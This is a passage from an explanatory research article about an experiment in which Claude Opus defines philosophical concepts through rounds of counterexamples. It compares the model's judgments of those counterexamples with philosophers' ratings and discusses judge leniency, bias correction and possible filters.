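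### People accept half as many counterexamples

Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 counterexamples from the first, third and fifth rounds of chains that Opus had played without history. They didn't know which round each came from. On average, they accepted 32% as valid, while Opus accepted 60%. The published figures imply these counts for the 300 individual human verdicts:

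| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejects | 12 | 108 |

A given person agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections of counterexamples but only 47% of its acceptances, so Opus's acceptance of a counterexample is weak evidence that a philosopher would accept it.

Opus agreed with people on 64% of the verdicts. That sounds respectable, but a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them on 68%. Drucker and Mahowald therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

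κ = (a − e) / (1 − e),

where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement one would expect if the two raters accepted counterexamples at their usual rates but independently of each other. For Opus and an average person, e is 0.60 × 0.32 + 0.40 × 0.68 ≈ 0.46, so κ is about 0.33. For the judge that rejects everything, κ is 0.

The published agreement values range from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and each individual rater, and from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people. Against the majority verdict of the five people, Opus reached 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.59). Its ratings of each counterexample's importance also correlated with theirs (r = 0.59). So Opus can distinguish better counterexamples from worse ones to some extent, but it accepts them much more readily than people do.

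The human raters often disagreed with each other too, and pairs of them gave the same verdict on only 57–78% of the items. One definition said that to accuse is "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted this as valid. A fourth thought it was an accusation that the definition already covered. The fifth pointed out that the definition is ambiguous, because it could mean saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong, or saying that what they did was wrong. Identifying an ambiguity like this is arguably more useful than any of the verdicts.

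### Correcting for a lenient judge

Researchers can correct for a judge that is consistently lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) studied language models that judged feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. The models correctly identified over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A small set of human labels was enough to estimate this bias and correct the overall figures to within 1.2%.

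One can try a crude version of this here. If Opus accepts a share a of the counterexamples in some round, and people agree with its acceptances and rejections as often as they did in the sample, they would accept about

0.47 × a + 0.10 × (1 − a).

The fall from 48% to 9% then becomes one from about 28% to 13%. Drucker and Mahowald suggest reading Opus's figures as upper bounds on what people would accept. That is reasonable for the early rounds, but once Opus rejects nearly everything, the valid counterexamples it rejects could outnumber the invalid ones it accepts. Nobody has checked whether the sample's rates hold for late rounds or mixed chains, because people rated no counterexamples from either.

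Some other model judges are also lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate computers and found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, or about two for the strongest judges. Here, Opus made eight extra acceptances for every extra rejection.

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) found the opposite bias in most models. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard, treated them as correct, and made a faulty version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. GPT-5.2 without reasoning caught 96.2% of the faulty definitions but also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones. In a sample of these wrong rejections, 86% rested on bad reasoning, often a made-up fault. A critic with this bias would repeatedly introduce false problems into the counterexample loop.

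Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, accepting 74.6% of the correct definitions but also 37.0% of the faulty ones, often after identifying what was missing. Opus 4.6 was lenient towards definitions and Opus 4.5 towards objections to them, so perhaps both tend to approve whatever they are asked to assess. In any case, a different judge could have produced quite different validity rates for the same chains.

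### A game without rules

Drucker and Mahowald's chain for the concept of a game shows how a doubtful counterexample can make a definition worse. The starting definition and the first two counterexamples below are theirs. The repairs and the last counterexample are invented to show how this happens.

1. *Definition:* A game is an activity done for fun.
2. *Counterexample:* A stressed professional plays poker without enjoying it.
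3. *Repair:* A game is an activity with fixed rules that people typically do for fun.
4. *Counterexample:* Children play make-believe with no fixed rules.
5. *Repair:* A game is an activity with fixed rules, or with roles that participants make up as they go along, that people typically do for fun.
6. *Counterexample:* Guests at a costume party invent characters to go with their outfits.

All five people and Opus accepted the poker player as a counterexample, since poker is still a game when one player is miserable. Opus also accepted the make-believe case, but four of the five people rejected it because they didn't think make-believe without rules is a game. If they are right, the definition in step 3 correctly excluded the case and needed no repair. The repair in step 5 makes the definition longer and wrong about the costume party, which the previous version had correctly excluded. The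 next call has a real flaw to fix and will probably add another clause. If its prompt omits the history, nothing in the prompt shows that the clause about roles was added in response to a bad objection.

The objection may not have been bad. Opus argued that developmental psychologists and game theorists treat make-believe as a game, and that people ordinarily call it one. The appeal to game theorists is odd, since they study strategic choices, but people do talk about children's games of make-believe, and the fifth rater found the claim plausible. Without an answer key, the best available standard is the majority judgment of the five raters.

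The poker player example shows the difference between good and bad repairs. A poor repair would define a game as an activity done for fun or, for professionals, for money. The philosopher Bernard Suits, whom Drucker and Mahowald mention as a defender of the view that games can be defined, instead defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. This definition is short and doesn't require enjoyment, so it covers the professional without an exception.

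The loop had no step for rejecting a counterexample, since the repairing model was instructed to revise the definition. In another chain, the definition of a neighbour required close proximity, and Opus objected that a rural family's nearest neighbour might live two miles away. As the judge, Opus rejected its own counterexample because what counts as close depends on the setting, and all the human raters rejected it too. But Opus judged it only after the chain was finished, too late to prevent a needless repair.

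### Why more rounds didn't help

Weak critics seem to be the main problem. Even a lenient judge rejected most of the counterexamples, and Opus alone did better than the mixed models, though that could be partly because mixing models did some harm, as Drucker and Mahowald note. The judge's leniency can't have caused the bad repairs, because the judge played no part in the chains. The leniency only makes the critics look better than they were.

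The repairs also contributed, because the models kept adding special cases despite being told not to. Drucker and Mahowald suspect that models treat length as a sign of quality. If Opus shares this bias as a judge, the later definitions may be less accurate than their ratings suggest, and the plateau could hide a decline. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found less of this bias in stronger judges, with a score of about 0.13 compared with 0.55 for the weakest, but all the judges showed some.

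Some of the concepts may have no stable definition. Wittgenstein argued that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities that he called family resemblances. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid also differed between concepts, and the differences were consistent across the six Opus chains. Opus judged 55% valid for "neighbour" and 52% for "to forgive", but only 12% for "mistake" and 15% for "to cheat".

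However, unstable repairs can also make definitions unstable. In the chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just have knowledge, came and went about four times in ten rounds. Only 23% of the counterexamples to "expert" were valid, or two to three per chain. Some of these changes must therefore have followed invalid counterexamples, unless the model that tagged the definitions made mistakes. Even a concept with a good definition would look unstable if a model rewrote the definition after every invalid counterexample.

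Models have trouble revising answers in general. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without new information. When the task was to guess a film's rating from a review, reconsidering reduced people's mean squared error by about 18% but increased that of all five main models by 5–29%. On multiple-choice mathematics, people improved and the models hardly changed. Most of the models date from 2024, but Tao and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5.2.

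Repair loops can work well when something outside the model detects the errors. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated reasoning problems into executable logic programs, and revising the programs raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. A counterexample from another model instance is useful in the same way only if it is correct, and the repairing model has no program it can run to check this.

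### A single attempt and a filter

Drucker and Mahowald did not compare the loop with a single pass. The improvement over the first two rounds is relative to a simple starting sentence that Drucker wrote. Opus might write an equally good definition in one call if asked to consider counterexamples first, in which case the loop would add nothing. Drucker and Mahowald also didn't have people play the game, so it is unclear whether philosophers would do better in ten quick rounds.

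The comparison would need a better measure than one model's ratings. Drucker and Mahowald assume only that people largely agree about which cases fall under a concept. Researchers could therefore collect cases on which nearly everyone agrees, keep them hidden from the models, and count how many each definition classifies correctly. Single attempts should get as much computation as the loop, including the chance to start over. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on an open-ended task and found that trying again did about as well as more guided forms of reflection.

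Another obvious change is to check each counterexample before repairing the definition. If Opus had filtered the 60 rated counterexamples, the share of favourable human verdicts would have risen from 32% to 47%, but the filter would also have removed an eighth of the favourable verdicts. That would help, but most verdicts on the remaining counterexamples would still be rejections. A vote among several copies of Opus would probably change little, because they would share most of their errors. Training a filter on expert verdicts seems more promising, since the trained judge of philosophical critiques improved mainly by no longer accepting bad ones.

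A person could also act as the filter. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes such a system for refining a model's instructions. The model suggests difficult cases and revisions, and a person decides which to adopt. To refine a definition this way, the person would read one short case per round, which takes little time compared with inventing the cases.

There seems to be no published follow-up that adds a single-pass baseline or a trained or human filter. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable model when Drucker and Mahowald ran their experiment, and newer models may be better critics. A repeat with a newer model should have people rate counterexamples from the late rounds too, and should use a different model as the judge.
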